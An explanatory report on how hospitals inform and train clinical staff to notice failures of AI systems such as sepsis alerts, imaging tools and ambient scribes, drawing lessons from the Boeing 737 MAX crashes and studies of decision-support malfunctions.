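# Informing and Training Clinical Staff to Recognise AI Failures

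## AI in a clinical workflow and the staff it affects

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, warn staff when patients are getting worse, draft notes and answer clinical questions. Each system is part of a clinical workflow, the series of tasks and handovers through which staff examine, diagnose and treat patients and record their care. All these systems sometimes fail, and hospitals commonly rely on a nurse or doctor to notice. What staff should know beforehand and whether training helps them notice failures are questions for patient safety research, law and human factors (the study of how people work with tools and with one another).

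### The main kinds of clinical AI

Image-reading systems take an X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of the retina and return a finding, a mark on a suspicious region or a place in the queue based on urgency (triage). The clinician's role varies. In breast screening, the software and the radiologist both look for cancers, and the radiologist decides which to follow up. With IDx-DR, a system for diabetic eye disease, a general practitioner can refer a patient without interpreting the photograph. Both examples come from *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), the field's professional body in the UK. The paper also describes the use of Google Health's retinal system in clinics in Thailand, where the software rejected many photographs that human readers could have graded. As a result, staff retook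 photographs, waiting times grew, and clinics made unnecessary referrals.

Deterioration alerts come from a model that takes in vital signs and laboratory values from the patient's electronic record as they arrive, computes a risk score, and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold. Sepsis is a prominent target, and results have been mixed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours on alerts from one system, TREWS, than when they left the alerts unaddressed. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The review also reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of sepsis cases when outsiders tested it, and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

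An ambient AI scribe is a documentation tool that records a clinical conversation and drafts the note. Intensive-care doctors in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* describe finishing their notes at home, which helps explain why a scribe appeals to them. One of them also said that writing the note, though painful, "helps me to crystallize my thinking", and a scribe could remove that check along with the typing. Errors in a drafted note can also spread, because later clinicians read it and, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, some sepsis models take clinical notes as input.

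Patients use chatbots based on large language models to check symptoms, and clinicians use them to get advice on cases. These models learn to generate replies from huge amounts of text. *Black Box Warning*, written about an earlier generation of models, warned that users easily overlook confabulations, which are content the model has made up. Models have improved a great deal since then, but made-up statements still look the same as accurate ones.

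### A sepsis alert, from data entry to treatment

One example is a general hospital whose emergency department runs a sepsis alert. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. In the United States, about 1.7 million adults a year are admitted to hospital with sepsis, and 350,000 of them die there or are discharged to a hospice, according to *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements* (2023), guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hospitals want a warning because early treatment saves lives.

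The hospital is imaginary, but most of its details come from two American systems, COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) evaluated COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency doctors who worked with Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital.

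The workflow starts when a triage nurse enters a patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure. Once an hour, sepsis prediction software combines these values with laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medication to calculate the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. It writes the score into the patient's record. If the score is above the threshold, the software shows an alert with the values that raised the score most, but only when a nurse opens that patient's chart.

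The nurse then picks one of three answers: no infection suspected, treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. In San Diego, nurses chose to notify the doctor in over half of cases and left about 6% of alerts unanswered. Choosing "no infection suspected" blocks further alerts on that patient for 8 hours, and choosing either of the other answers blocks them for 12.

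Boussina and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, accepting that most alerts would be wrong. Earlier work had found that about 20% of alerts were correct at that setting. Each nurse saw an average of 1.65 alerts a month. If the 20% held in daily use, a nurse saw a correct alert about once every three months and had very little chance to learn what the system gets right.

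When the nurse notifies the doctor, the doctor gets a chat message (at Duke, a phone call) and examines the patient. If it looks like sepsis, the doctor orders a standard bundle: a blood lactate measurement, blood cultures, intravenous antibiotics and fluids. The nurse's answer seems to make a large difference to how soon treatment starts. For one typical patient who did have sepsis, the San Diego figures imply antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse chose to notify the doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Some of that gap probably arose because the patients nurses notified doctors about looked more ill.

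The antibiotic order goes to the pharmacy. *Reducing Time to Antibiotic Delivery in Pediatric Patients with Suspected Sepsis* traced the steps after a positive sepsis screen at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh and identified a standard order set, a phone call from nurse to pharmacy, and delivery by pneumatic tube. The pharmacist doesn't need to see a risk score for any of these. Meanwhile, a phlebotomist draws blood, and the laboratory measures the lactate and grows the cultures.

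Then the results go back into the record and affect the next hour's score, so a mislabelled tube can change an alert that nobody in the laboratory has ever seen. Orders can also affect the score. The model in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* counts antibiotic orders, so its score rises once a doctor has already acted. An emergency doctor at Duke suspected that blood culture orders had a similar effect, and offered to bet that each one would bring a call from Sepsis Watch sixty minutes later.

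### Who uses the alert and who only lives with it

A user is a staff member who operates an AI system or reads its output directly, like the nurse who opens the chart in the example. Affected staff are everyone whose work depends on the output, including people who never open the system, such as the pharmacist, the phlebotomist and the laboratory scientist. The doctor is a user if they look up the score in the record, but is affected without being a user if they hear of it from the nurse.

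Duke gave the rapid-response nurses, who watched the Sepsis Watch screen from another part of the hospital, extensive training in person, while the emergency doctors heard about the programme in faculty meetings and by email. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that, early on, doctors who took the calls did not know who was ringing or why, and some doctors feared that the programme would expose them to malpractice suits. Doctors also asked why a patient scored as high risk, which the nurses could not explain because Sepsis Watch gives no reasons. This evidence comes from 15 people at one hospital. Four of them had helped to design the programme, but that would more likely make the findings too favourable than too critical. Elish and Watkins also studied Sepsis Watch, in *Repairing Innovation*, and found that the nurses did most of the often hidden work of fitting it into the hospital's hierarchy.

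These accounts barely mention the pharmacy or the laboratory, which come later in the workflow. CDC guidance on sepsis care in general calls for pharmacy to be represented in most hospital sepsis programmes, but asks only for "ad hoc" involvement of microbiology, laboratory medicine and phlebotomy. A hospital that used this guidance to decide whom to tell about a new alert would tell the laboratory last.

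### Malfunctions and the ways people rely on machines

A malfunction is any failure of the AI system, its data or its connections to do what the workflow relies on them to do. If the link that carries lactate results into the record breaks overnight and the model keeps scoring patients without them, that is a malfunction, even though the model works as built. An AI error is a single wrong output. Duke doctors mentioned false alarms on patients with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, which are AI errors that any hospital with such an alert should expect.

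Mosier and colleagues define automation bias as the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring). A nurse shows this bias by responding to an alert's colour and wording without looking at the patient. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when a doctor gives antibiotics and fluids to a patient with lung disease because the alert fired, despite no sign of infection. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a confused, feverish patient scores below the threshold and the nurse, seeing no alert, calls nobody. If the threshold catches 80% of sepsis cases, one septic patient in five is exposed to omission errors.

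Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, and it can set in long before anything goes wrong. After a quiet month, for example, a night nurse might stop doing the routine sepsis screen and leave it to the software. Some authors, including CIEHF, use the term interchangeably with automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* distinguishes the two. Many nurses fit its description of the people least likely to catch an error, who have a generally reliable system, several tasks at once and a shift that is nearly over.

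Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. For the sepsis nurse, this means ringing the doctor about a patient who still looks stable but whose results are worsening, and answering "no infection suspected" for the lung patient after an examination. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right four times out of five but make the system useless, so a hospital learns very little from counting how often staff overrule it.

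Trusting an AI system too much differs from trusting a colleague too much. A senior doctor who wrongly believes a junior's report that a patient's chest is clear has relied on someone who examined the patient, whose habits the senior knows and who can answer questions. COMPOSER lists the values behind a score, but staff cannot ask it what it overlooked. The difference is even greater when neither raises a concern. Staff do not treat the lack of a call from a colleague on another ward as a finding, but when a system scores every patient every hour, the absence of an alert looks like a negative test. Automation bias reportedly has its strongest effect when a machine's output is that a case is normal.

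The two mistakes can also combine. A doctor who starts antibiotics because the Sepsis Watch nurse called is trusting a colleague. If the nurse called only because the patient's card on the screen was red, the automation bias happened one step earlier, where the doctor could not see it. The pharmacist who fills the order is trusting a prescription and shows no automation bias, so a lecture on the dangers of trusting AI would do little to help.

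### The human-factors view

The discipline of human factors exists largely to resist the easy conclusion that the nurse is to blame. Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022), in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, describe it as the study of human work and work systems. A work system includes the people, their tasks and technologies, the physical surroundings, the organisation and outside pressures. Sujan and colleagues complain that hospitals usually focus on the technology when they bring in AI, and expect staff to adapt.

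On this view, a missed case of sepsis raises questions that have little to do with anyone's diligence, such as whether a nurse had reason to open the chart or whether an earlier answer had blocked the alert. At Duke, nurses avoided calling doctors around shift changes and sometimes waited for more results before calling, which used up some of the time gained by the early warning. The white paper also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation", in which a machine takes over the routine work and people must step in when it fails, using skills they no longer practise.

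Training is one of the eight principles. Staff need a basic understanding of how the AI works and chances to keep up their own skills, and in their 2022 article Sujan and colleagues add that staff need protected time for this in working hours. But CIEHF puts design first and warns that training should not distract from the need for good technology. These are expert recommendations, and Sujan and colleagues note how few human-factors studies of healthcare AI exist. All three also helped to write the CIEHF white paper, so the article and the white paper amount to one opinion.

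### Four ways to prepare staff

"Training" covers several quite different things, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

Notification is telling staff that a system is in use, what it does and when it changes. The emails to Duke's doctors are one example. The usual example of what can go wrong without notification is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about a new automatic control function. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, such as knowing that a model can perform worse on patients unlike those it was trained on. Sandhu and colleagues want health professional schools to teach it.

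Product-specific training covers one system and its limits. It teaches a nurse, for example, that an alert appears only when the chart is open, is right about one time in five, and is suppressed for hours after someone responds to it. Failure-exposure training puts people through real or staged failures. In a simulated shift, a plainly septic patient might get no alert because the laboratory link has dropped, and the nurse either notices the failure or learns of it afterwards. Duke's preparation included individual patient cases, but the team chose them to show that the model could detect sepsis hours before the clinical diagnosis. Watching a system succeed is a kind of product-specific training, and it may even make staff check less.

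Guidance documents tend to assume that preparation of this kind works. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes a hypothetical automatic insulin pump that fails to recognise that a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar. A clinician who has been trained on the pump's "potentially inappropriate behaviours", and who can see an explanation of its decisions, notices the problem and intervenes. The outcome depends on the clinician noticing, but an invented example cannot show whether real staff can learn to do so on a busy shift with a system that is usually reliable. If they can, it is still unclear whether training the nurse who sees the alert is enough, or whether the hospital must also train the doctors, pharmacists and laboratory staff who work with its consequences.

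## Telling staff that an AI system is in use

The best-known argument for telling all staff about an AI system draws on two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. In a 2020 commentary in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, John Mongan and Marc Kohli, radiologists at the University of California, San Francisco, drew five lessons from the crashes for radiology. The third, as the trade publication HealthExec summarises it, is that people who work with AI must know that the system exists, and need training in how it should work and how it is likely to fail.

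Their other lessons are about design and regulation. A malfunctioning system can be worse than none, connecting an AI system to its inputs and outputs takes as much care as building it, software that acts by itself needs clear alerts and a quick way to turn it off, and regulation may not be enough to protect patients. Diagnostic Imaging gives one of Mongan's examples, in which software ranks scans by urgency but the worklist uses the opposite number scale, so the most urgent scans go to the bottom. Radiologists who don't know that software ranks the list have little reason to suspect its order.

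### How MCAS worked and why pilots had not heard of it

The software at the centre of both crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one of them. When that sensor's reading passed a threshold that depended on speed and altitude, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches, but it could start again five seconds after they released them, and with a faulty sensor it kept repeating. To end the cycle, pilots had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches and then adjust it by hand.

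This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff that is harshly critical of Boeing. It says pilots did not know about MCAS largely for a commercial reason, which was that Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual in March 2016 and from the FAA's own report on the aircraft in January 2017. The FAA agreed both times.

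After the first crash, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the MCAS function and the "trained pilot are part of the system", meaning that pilots were the backup if MCAS failed. But Boeing had never told pilots about MCAS. Hospitals likewise make clinicians the backup when they expect them to catch an AI system's errors.

### The argument in four premises

Mongan's claim is that uninformed people are less likely to detect a failure, which makes each failure more dangerous. As an argument for notifying all affected staff, this needs four premises:

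- Nobody can diagnose a failure of a system they do not know about.
- Knowing about the system changes what people do.
- The notice reaches everyone affected.
- The benefit of the notice exceeds the burden of one more notice.

The aircraft in the first crash had nearly crashed on a flight the day before, which is a partial counterexample. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. That pilot had almost certainly never heard of MCAS, but the symptom resembled a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which 737 pilots already had a checklist, and the same remedy worked.

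The handover failed because the captain logged several warnings but did not mention the cutout switches. The next crew took off without the information that might have helped them most, fought MCAS through more than 20 activations, and crashed into the Java Sea. The captain may have had other reasons for the omission, but a pilot who does not know that software can move the stabiliser has less reason to report the movement as a separate fault.

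Staff who do not know that an AI system is in use can still notice some of its errors. A pharmacist who has never heard of the sepsis alert can still query an odd antibiotic order. The same pharmacist is much less likely to suspect a software fault after seeing eight odd orders in a week, and would not know whom to call about it. Not knowing about the system probably hinders staff less in handling a single case than in connecting several.

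For some systems, though, the premise holds almost completely. Mongan's example is AI image reconstruction, which turns a scanner's raw data into a picture and is designed to go unnoticed. If the software smooths away a small lesion, the radiologist sees a clean scan, with nothing unusual to match against a known fault. A radiologist who doesn't know that AI produced the picture has no reason to suspect that it left something out.

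Knowing that an automated system is in use often doesn't change how people behave, and there is plenty of evidence of this from pilots. When Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, the crew knew about the auto-throttle, which regulates engine thrust and speed, but relied on it without realising that they had set it up wrongly or knowing what it was doing. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a perspective by eye specialists and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, uses this crash to show that misplaced trust persists even in a mature safety system.

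An article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) cites aviation studies and incident reports in which pilots frequently failed to monitor important flight indicators, or to disengage the autopilot when it malfunctioned. Airline pilots all know about the autopilot. Some Duke doctors were likewise puzzled by the nurses' calls despite the emails about Sepsis Watch. Knowing that a system exists seems to have little influence on behaviour unless people also know what to look for and what to do. Laboratory experiments that compare warnings with practice test this more directly than accident reports do.

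A notice about an AI system may not reach everyone who needs it. Boeing sent its fullest message about MCAS to airlines, its own regional managers and its service bases, and each airline then had to pass it on to its pilots. In a hospital, the message may go from the developer to the IT department, then to heads of department, and then by email to staff, some of whom may not read it. An agency nurse on a first night shift is among the last to receive it, and the laboratory may not receive it at all.

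A notice can also fail to make clear what it means in practice. The Boeing 737 MAX had an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software fault disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing knew this from August 2017, planned a fix for 2020, and told airlines only after the first crash. Even then, its bulletin listed the alert among the possible signs of trouble and added, in brackets, that it applied if the airline had installed a certain optional indicator. Pilots had to work out for themselves that an alert they might be relying on did not work on most aircraft.

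Notices cost little to issue, but they take up staff attention, which is the greater burden. When the FAA ordered changes to the Boeing 737 MAX flight manual after the first crash, its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) put the cost at one hour's labour, or $85, for each of 45 US aircraft. Doctors already struggle with alert fatigue from older decision-support software, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's 2019 commentary on the crashes, *A Healthcare Frame for the Boeing Crashes*. A hospital with 30 AI tools, each updated four times a year, would send 120 notices a year if it told all staff about every update, and most staff would soon stop opening them.

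In their complaint, the pilots asked to be told only about software that could take control away from them, not about every piece of software on the aircraft. This suggests that a hospital should notify staff about an AI system if its failure would change what they ought to do, or if they are well placed to spot a failure. By that test, laboratory staff should be told about the sepsis alert because its score uses their results, while physiotherapists probably do not need to be told.

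### The second crash as a test of notification

Summaries of Mongan and Kohli's commentary describe the crews of both aircraft as unaware of MCAS. That description fits the first crash. It is hard to accept without qualification for the second, because the official record shows that airlines had received three messages four months earlier.

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the first crash, Boeing issued a bulletin describing how a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly and telling pilots to use the cutout switches. The bulletin did not name MCAS. On 7 November the FAA issued its emergency directive, which gave airlines three days to add the procedure for a runaway stabiliser to their flight manuals. The directive did not name MCAS either. The FAA's head later explained that the agency had removed the name from an earlier draft because pilots would not find it in their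 manuals and it might distract them in an emergency. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent the message that named MCAS and explained what triggered it, how far and how fast it moved the stabiliser, and that it could repeat.

Regulators in several countries, including Ethiopia, then ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions, "but not formal training", according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

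One explanation is that the notices were bad. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive did not explain how MCAS used the sensor, so pilots could not understand how it worked. She also said that its long list of possible signs did not single out an MCAS failure, and that such a failure would look and feel significantly different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabiliser. This last difference weakens the FAA's reason for leaving out the name MCAS. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigators objected to Boeing's phrase about a sensor failure "during manual flight only". Readers could take it to mean that the sensor itself could fail only when the autopilot was off.

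Another explanation is that no written notice could have been enough. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. A 2016 dissertation cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds after a startling event to regain their full mental abilities. Pilots who read a bulletin in November would still face most of that delay in March. Yet in January 2019 Boeing was still proposing that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it.

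The remedy may also have been inadequate. According to the Ethiopian authorities' preliminary report, published a month after the crash, the crew used the cutout switches and then could not adjust the stabiliser by hand. If so, they had received the central instruction and followed it.

Investigators still disagree about how much the crew could have done. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued in 2022 that the crew could have recovered using the procedures available at the time if they had managed the event appropriately. France's air accident investigation bureau, BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian findings about MCAS but wanted more analysis of how the crew performed between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS activation. Both views are compatible with Endsley's, because a startled crew that has never practised a recovery procedure may be unable to carry it out.

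The second crash therefore suggests that notification is not a sufficient safeguard, but it provides little evidence about whether notification helps. Clear wording, simulator practice and a remedy that worked at high speed were all missing, so the accident doesn't show which of them would have saved the aircraft. The FAA later replaced its directive with one that required new flight-control software and a test of the sensors, as well as revised procedures for the crew.

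### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Medicine has borrowed much from flight safety, including surgical checklists and simulation training, and Ong and colleagues think it should borrow more. They also list differences between the two fields, several of which affect what a notice can do.

A notice to clinicians can rarely list a sign that always means the AI system has failed, because patients vary much more than aircraft of the same model. If two sensors on a 737 disagree, something is broken, but if a patient's lactate seems inconsistent with the system's score, the patient may simply be unusual.

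Aviation engineers also set explicit limits on automation. For example, pilots may not use an automatic landing system above a maximum crosswind. Large language models have no comparable boundary. A hospital that introduces a chatbot should say so in the notice, since a neat list of failure conditions would falsely reassure staff. MCAS was easier to describe than a chatbot or a sepsis model because it followed fixed rules, and Boeing could have explained its behaviour on one page.

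The FAA could send a notice to every known US operator of the MAX and set a deadline in days, whereas Ong and colleagues describe the equivalent structures in healthcare as more fragmented or less well funded. Pilots also rehearse emergencies regularly, and the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. A notice therefore adds to a pilot's existing practice, while a nurse may receive only the notice.

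A nurse who doubts a sepsis score usually has time to examine the patient and ring someone, which the Boeing 737 MAX crews did not. But the crews felt the nose drop, whereas staff get no sign when the system fails to issue a sepsis alert.

The 737 MAX shows that an industry with decades of safety reform can still keep a critical system out of the manual. Ong and colleagues do not discuss the case, which makes aviation look like a more consistent model than it has been. The Petrie-Flom Center commentary asked whether aviation should remain the gold standard for patient safety, which goes too far on the evidence of one aircraft.

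### What a useful notice contains

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies ask for clear information about a system's purpose, the conditions in which it should work as intended, and its expected accuracy. They consider this information especially important for organisations that deploy AI, and possibly relevant to others whom it affects. Shafique, Chaudhry and Towbin (2023), in *Are the Pilots Onboard?*, likewise want radiologists to learn how well AI tools perform and how they fail.

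Staff on a shift need some more practical facts too, and the accidents suggest which. The MAX pilots needed to know that MCAS depended on a single sensor, so a notice should list the inputs. The Asiana crew needed to know what the auto-throttle was doing, so it should explain how to tell whether the system is working. The unrecorded use of the cutout switches is a reason to name someone who collects reports. For the imaginary hospital with the sepsis alert, two short notices might look like this:

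| | Nurses who see the alert | Laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates hourly the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours | The same. Expect some urgent lactates and blood cultures because of it |
| Inputs | Vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses, medication | Your results feed the next score |
| Where the output appears | In the patient's chart, only when you open it | Not on your screens |
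| Known failure conditions | About four alerts in five are wrong, and about one septic patient in five gets none. Your answer blocks new alerts for 8 or 12 hours | A mislabelled tube or a broken results link can change scores |
| How to tell that it is off | The latest score is more than an hour old | Results are waiting to transfer to the record |
| Whom to call | One number, day and night | The same number |
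| Latest change | Lower threshold from Monday: expect more alerts, and more false ones | None. Call before you change an analyser or a unit of measurement |

Unlike the others, the last entry for the laboratory is about how staff can affect the AI system. Staff who never use the system can break it by changing their own equipment, and they can warn the people who run it only if they know it exists.

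Notices about updates deserve as much care as the first notice. Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 and gave it more power over the stabiliser, but carried out several tests only on the earlier version. The FAA did not get a full picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019. If pilots had received an accurate description of the original design, it would have been wrong by the time they flew the aircraft. Similarly, if a hospital lowered an AI system's alert threshold, a nurse who had learned that one alert in five is correct would be relying on an outdated figure. That nurse needs the date of the change and the old and new false-alarm rates, not just a version number.

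### Model facts labels and the missing tests

One ready-made format, from Duke, is the one-page "Model Facts" label that Mark Sendak and colleagues published in 2020. Written for clinicians, it describes the model behind Sepsis Watch. It covers the model's purpose, target population, inputs and measured performance, gives directions for use, and warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation. It also lists reasons to stop using the model, such as large changes in the underlying data. The article presents the label's design but does not measure whether doctors and nurses read it, or whether those who do make better decisions.

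A label also doesn't help people who have no reason to look for it. The sources used here to support notifying pharmacists, phlebotomists and laboratory staff are a commentary, a consensus statement and a perspective, none of which is an experiment. The size of the safety benefit is unknown, regardless of what the law requires hospitals to tell these staff.

A hospital group could test fairly cheaply whether telling staff about an AI system helps them report its failures. It could brief the pharmacies and laboratories at half its sites before a new alert goes live, stage the same harmless failure at every site some months later, and compare how many reports reach the AI team and how quickly. It would also need to count false reports, because staff who have just heard about an AI system may start to blame it for ordinary mistakes.

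## Kinds of malfunction and which ones staff can see

Staff who know an AI system is in use can report only the failures they can notice. Some malfunctions put an absurd message on the screen, while others are silent failures, which produce no error message and leave the output looking normal. Staff usually notice a malfunction because the output contradicts something they can see or remember, such as the patient in the bed or the conversation they have just had.

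The documented cases fall into seven kinds: the system is down, it receives wrong or missing data, staff use it for patients it does not suit, it gets a single case wrong, it becomes less accurate overall, a software update changes its behaviour, or it invents or omits text in a note. These kinds overlap. For example, an update can cut off some of the data, and the missing data can make the system less accurate.

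### How hospitals found failures in older alert systems

The best records of who notices a malfunction predate current AI. The decision-support systems of the 2000s and 2010s mostly followed fixed rules written by experts, such as "if the patient has taken this drug for a year and has had no thyroid test, show a reminder". They did not learn from data, but their alerts appeared in the patient's record, as AI alerts do now, and relied on the same drug codes and laboratory results.

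*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. For each one, it uses alert counts from normal days to estimate how many alerts should have appeared, and compares that estimate with the number that did.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
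| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule kept the old one | 9,774 alerts missing | November 2009 to February 2013 | A researcher, by chance, while demonstrating the system |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers, on a graph, after it had ended |
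| All reminders | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Many users, immediately |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | A drug classification service failed after a server restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

Users quickly reported both malfunctions that added alerts. The two that removed alerts each lasted more than two years. (The figures count alerts, not patients, and one patient could trigger the same alert many times.)

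The amiodarone failure was especially hard to see. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their doctors still got the reminder. It failed only for patients who started the drug after the code changed. The reminder was not due until a patient had taken amiodarone for a year, so nothing looked different for the first twelve months. After that, reminders slowly became rarer. A doctor who saw the reminder for one patient and not for the next could reasonably assume the second patient had already had the test.

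*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) covers 68 cases from 14 American sites. Users reported 37 of them. Reviews of how often alerts fired uncovered 17, testing uncovered 5, and reviews of the reasons staff gave for overriding alerts uncovered 5. In one of the cases found through override reasons, emergency staff kept dismissing a suggestion to give insulin with comments like "Patient already received insulin". They had noticed the error and written it down, but it was discovered only when a researcher read the comments.

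The 37 user reports do not show that staff catch more than half of all malfunctions, because the largest group of cases came from interviews, and people can describe only the malfunctions they know about. The hospitals did not know about some of the other cases until the researchers plotted the alert counts. An alert fired when it should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire when it should have in 18. Users are much more likely to report wrong alerts than missing ones, so the real share of missing alerts is probably higher.

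The 2016 article also includes a small survey of doctors in charge of hospital information systems. Of the 29 who replied, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and only 6 from reviewing performance reports. None was totally confident that their hospital's checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

### When the system is down or its data are wrong

Staff may not notice even an outage. In one of the 68 cases, a hospital sent its imaging orders to an outside service that judged whether each scan was appropriate. The connection failed, and for four days no advice came back. The alert had been firing more than 1,000 times a day and then stopped, yet nobody complained. Automatic monitoring of the alert counts revealed the failure.

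Staff did better in a case described by Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025), a state agency that collects reports of safety incidents. The case involved pagers, not AI. One Sunday night, a nurse noticed that a pager was receiving no alarms for a patient with an abnormal heart rhythm. The nurse sent a test page, which did not arrive, then tested the unit's other pagers and found that none worked. The whole hospital had lost its pager alarms, and no other unit had noticed.

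This nurse had a patient whose heart rhythm should have been setting off alarms, and a simple way to test the equipment. A nurse relying on a sepsis alert usually has neither, because most ward patients should not trigger it and there is no test patient to try it on. Staff can still check how old the latest score is, if the screen shows this.

Staff can easily spot wrong data when the resulting advice contradicts the chart. In the aspirin case in Boston, the reminder was to start a drug already on the patient's medication list. Any doctor could see the contradiction, but finding and fixing the cause, a fault in a separate system, took several weeks. Staff can report a malfunction without being able to diagnose it.

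Sometimes the clinician and the AI system receive the same wrong information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe included 11 of them in its notes, including eight of the ten errors in interpreting what the patient had said. The other included 12, including all ten of those errors. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language hears the same wrong version, so the note matches the doctor's memory and even careful proofreading does not reveal the error. Only someone who understands both languages could catch it.

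### Unsuitable patients and single wrong answers

A model can work well on the patients its developers tested and badly on others. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a chest X-ray system its developers installed at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Its F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal scans it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, fell from 0.831 in the original setting to 0.653 at the hospital. Many of the scans it missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, and only 0.46% of its training images were labelled as showing these fractures.

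Part of the drop may have causes other than worse reading of the scans. Abnormal scans were less common at the hospital, which tends to lower an F1 score by itself, and the radiologists who set the standard had clinical information that the software lacked. But the missed fractures are worth a sentence in a training session, because nothing on the screen would warn a radiologist that the system is weak on ribs.

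Staff can also learn to recognise patients the system does not suit, if someone has told them which patients it does suit. A nurse can see that a patient is a child or is pregnant without knowing anything about machine learning. Staff can notice some mismatches without training. In one case Wright and colleagues collected, an analyst had typed the wrong minimum age into a rule, for example 10 instead of 16. The system began to suggest chlamydia tests for girls who were too young, and users reported it.

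Errors on a single case also vary in how easily staff can see them. *Radiation oncology at crossroads* (Bakhtiari, 2025) gives an invented example from radiotherapy, where AI software outlines the organs that the beam should avoid. While positioning the patient, the team notices a gap between the outlines of the brainstem and the spinal cord. The two are continuous in the body, so anyone who knows the anatomy can see that the outline is wrong. Staff have no such clue when the software misses a small tumour on a scan.

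Sometimes the output looks normal but staff can see a problem in the input. Researchers tested a commercial melanoma detector on the same skin lesions before and after marking them with surgical ink. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, differed by up to 40% depending on the ink. A clinic could teach staff in a minute to photograph lesions before marking them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues include this experiment among many others in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*.

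### When the system becomes less accurate overall

Dataset shift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes a model less accurate than when it was tested. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, sets out how doctors and hospital committees could recognise it.

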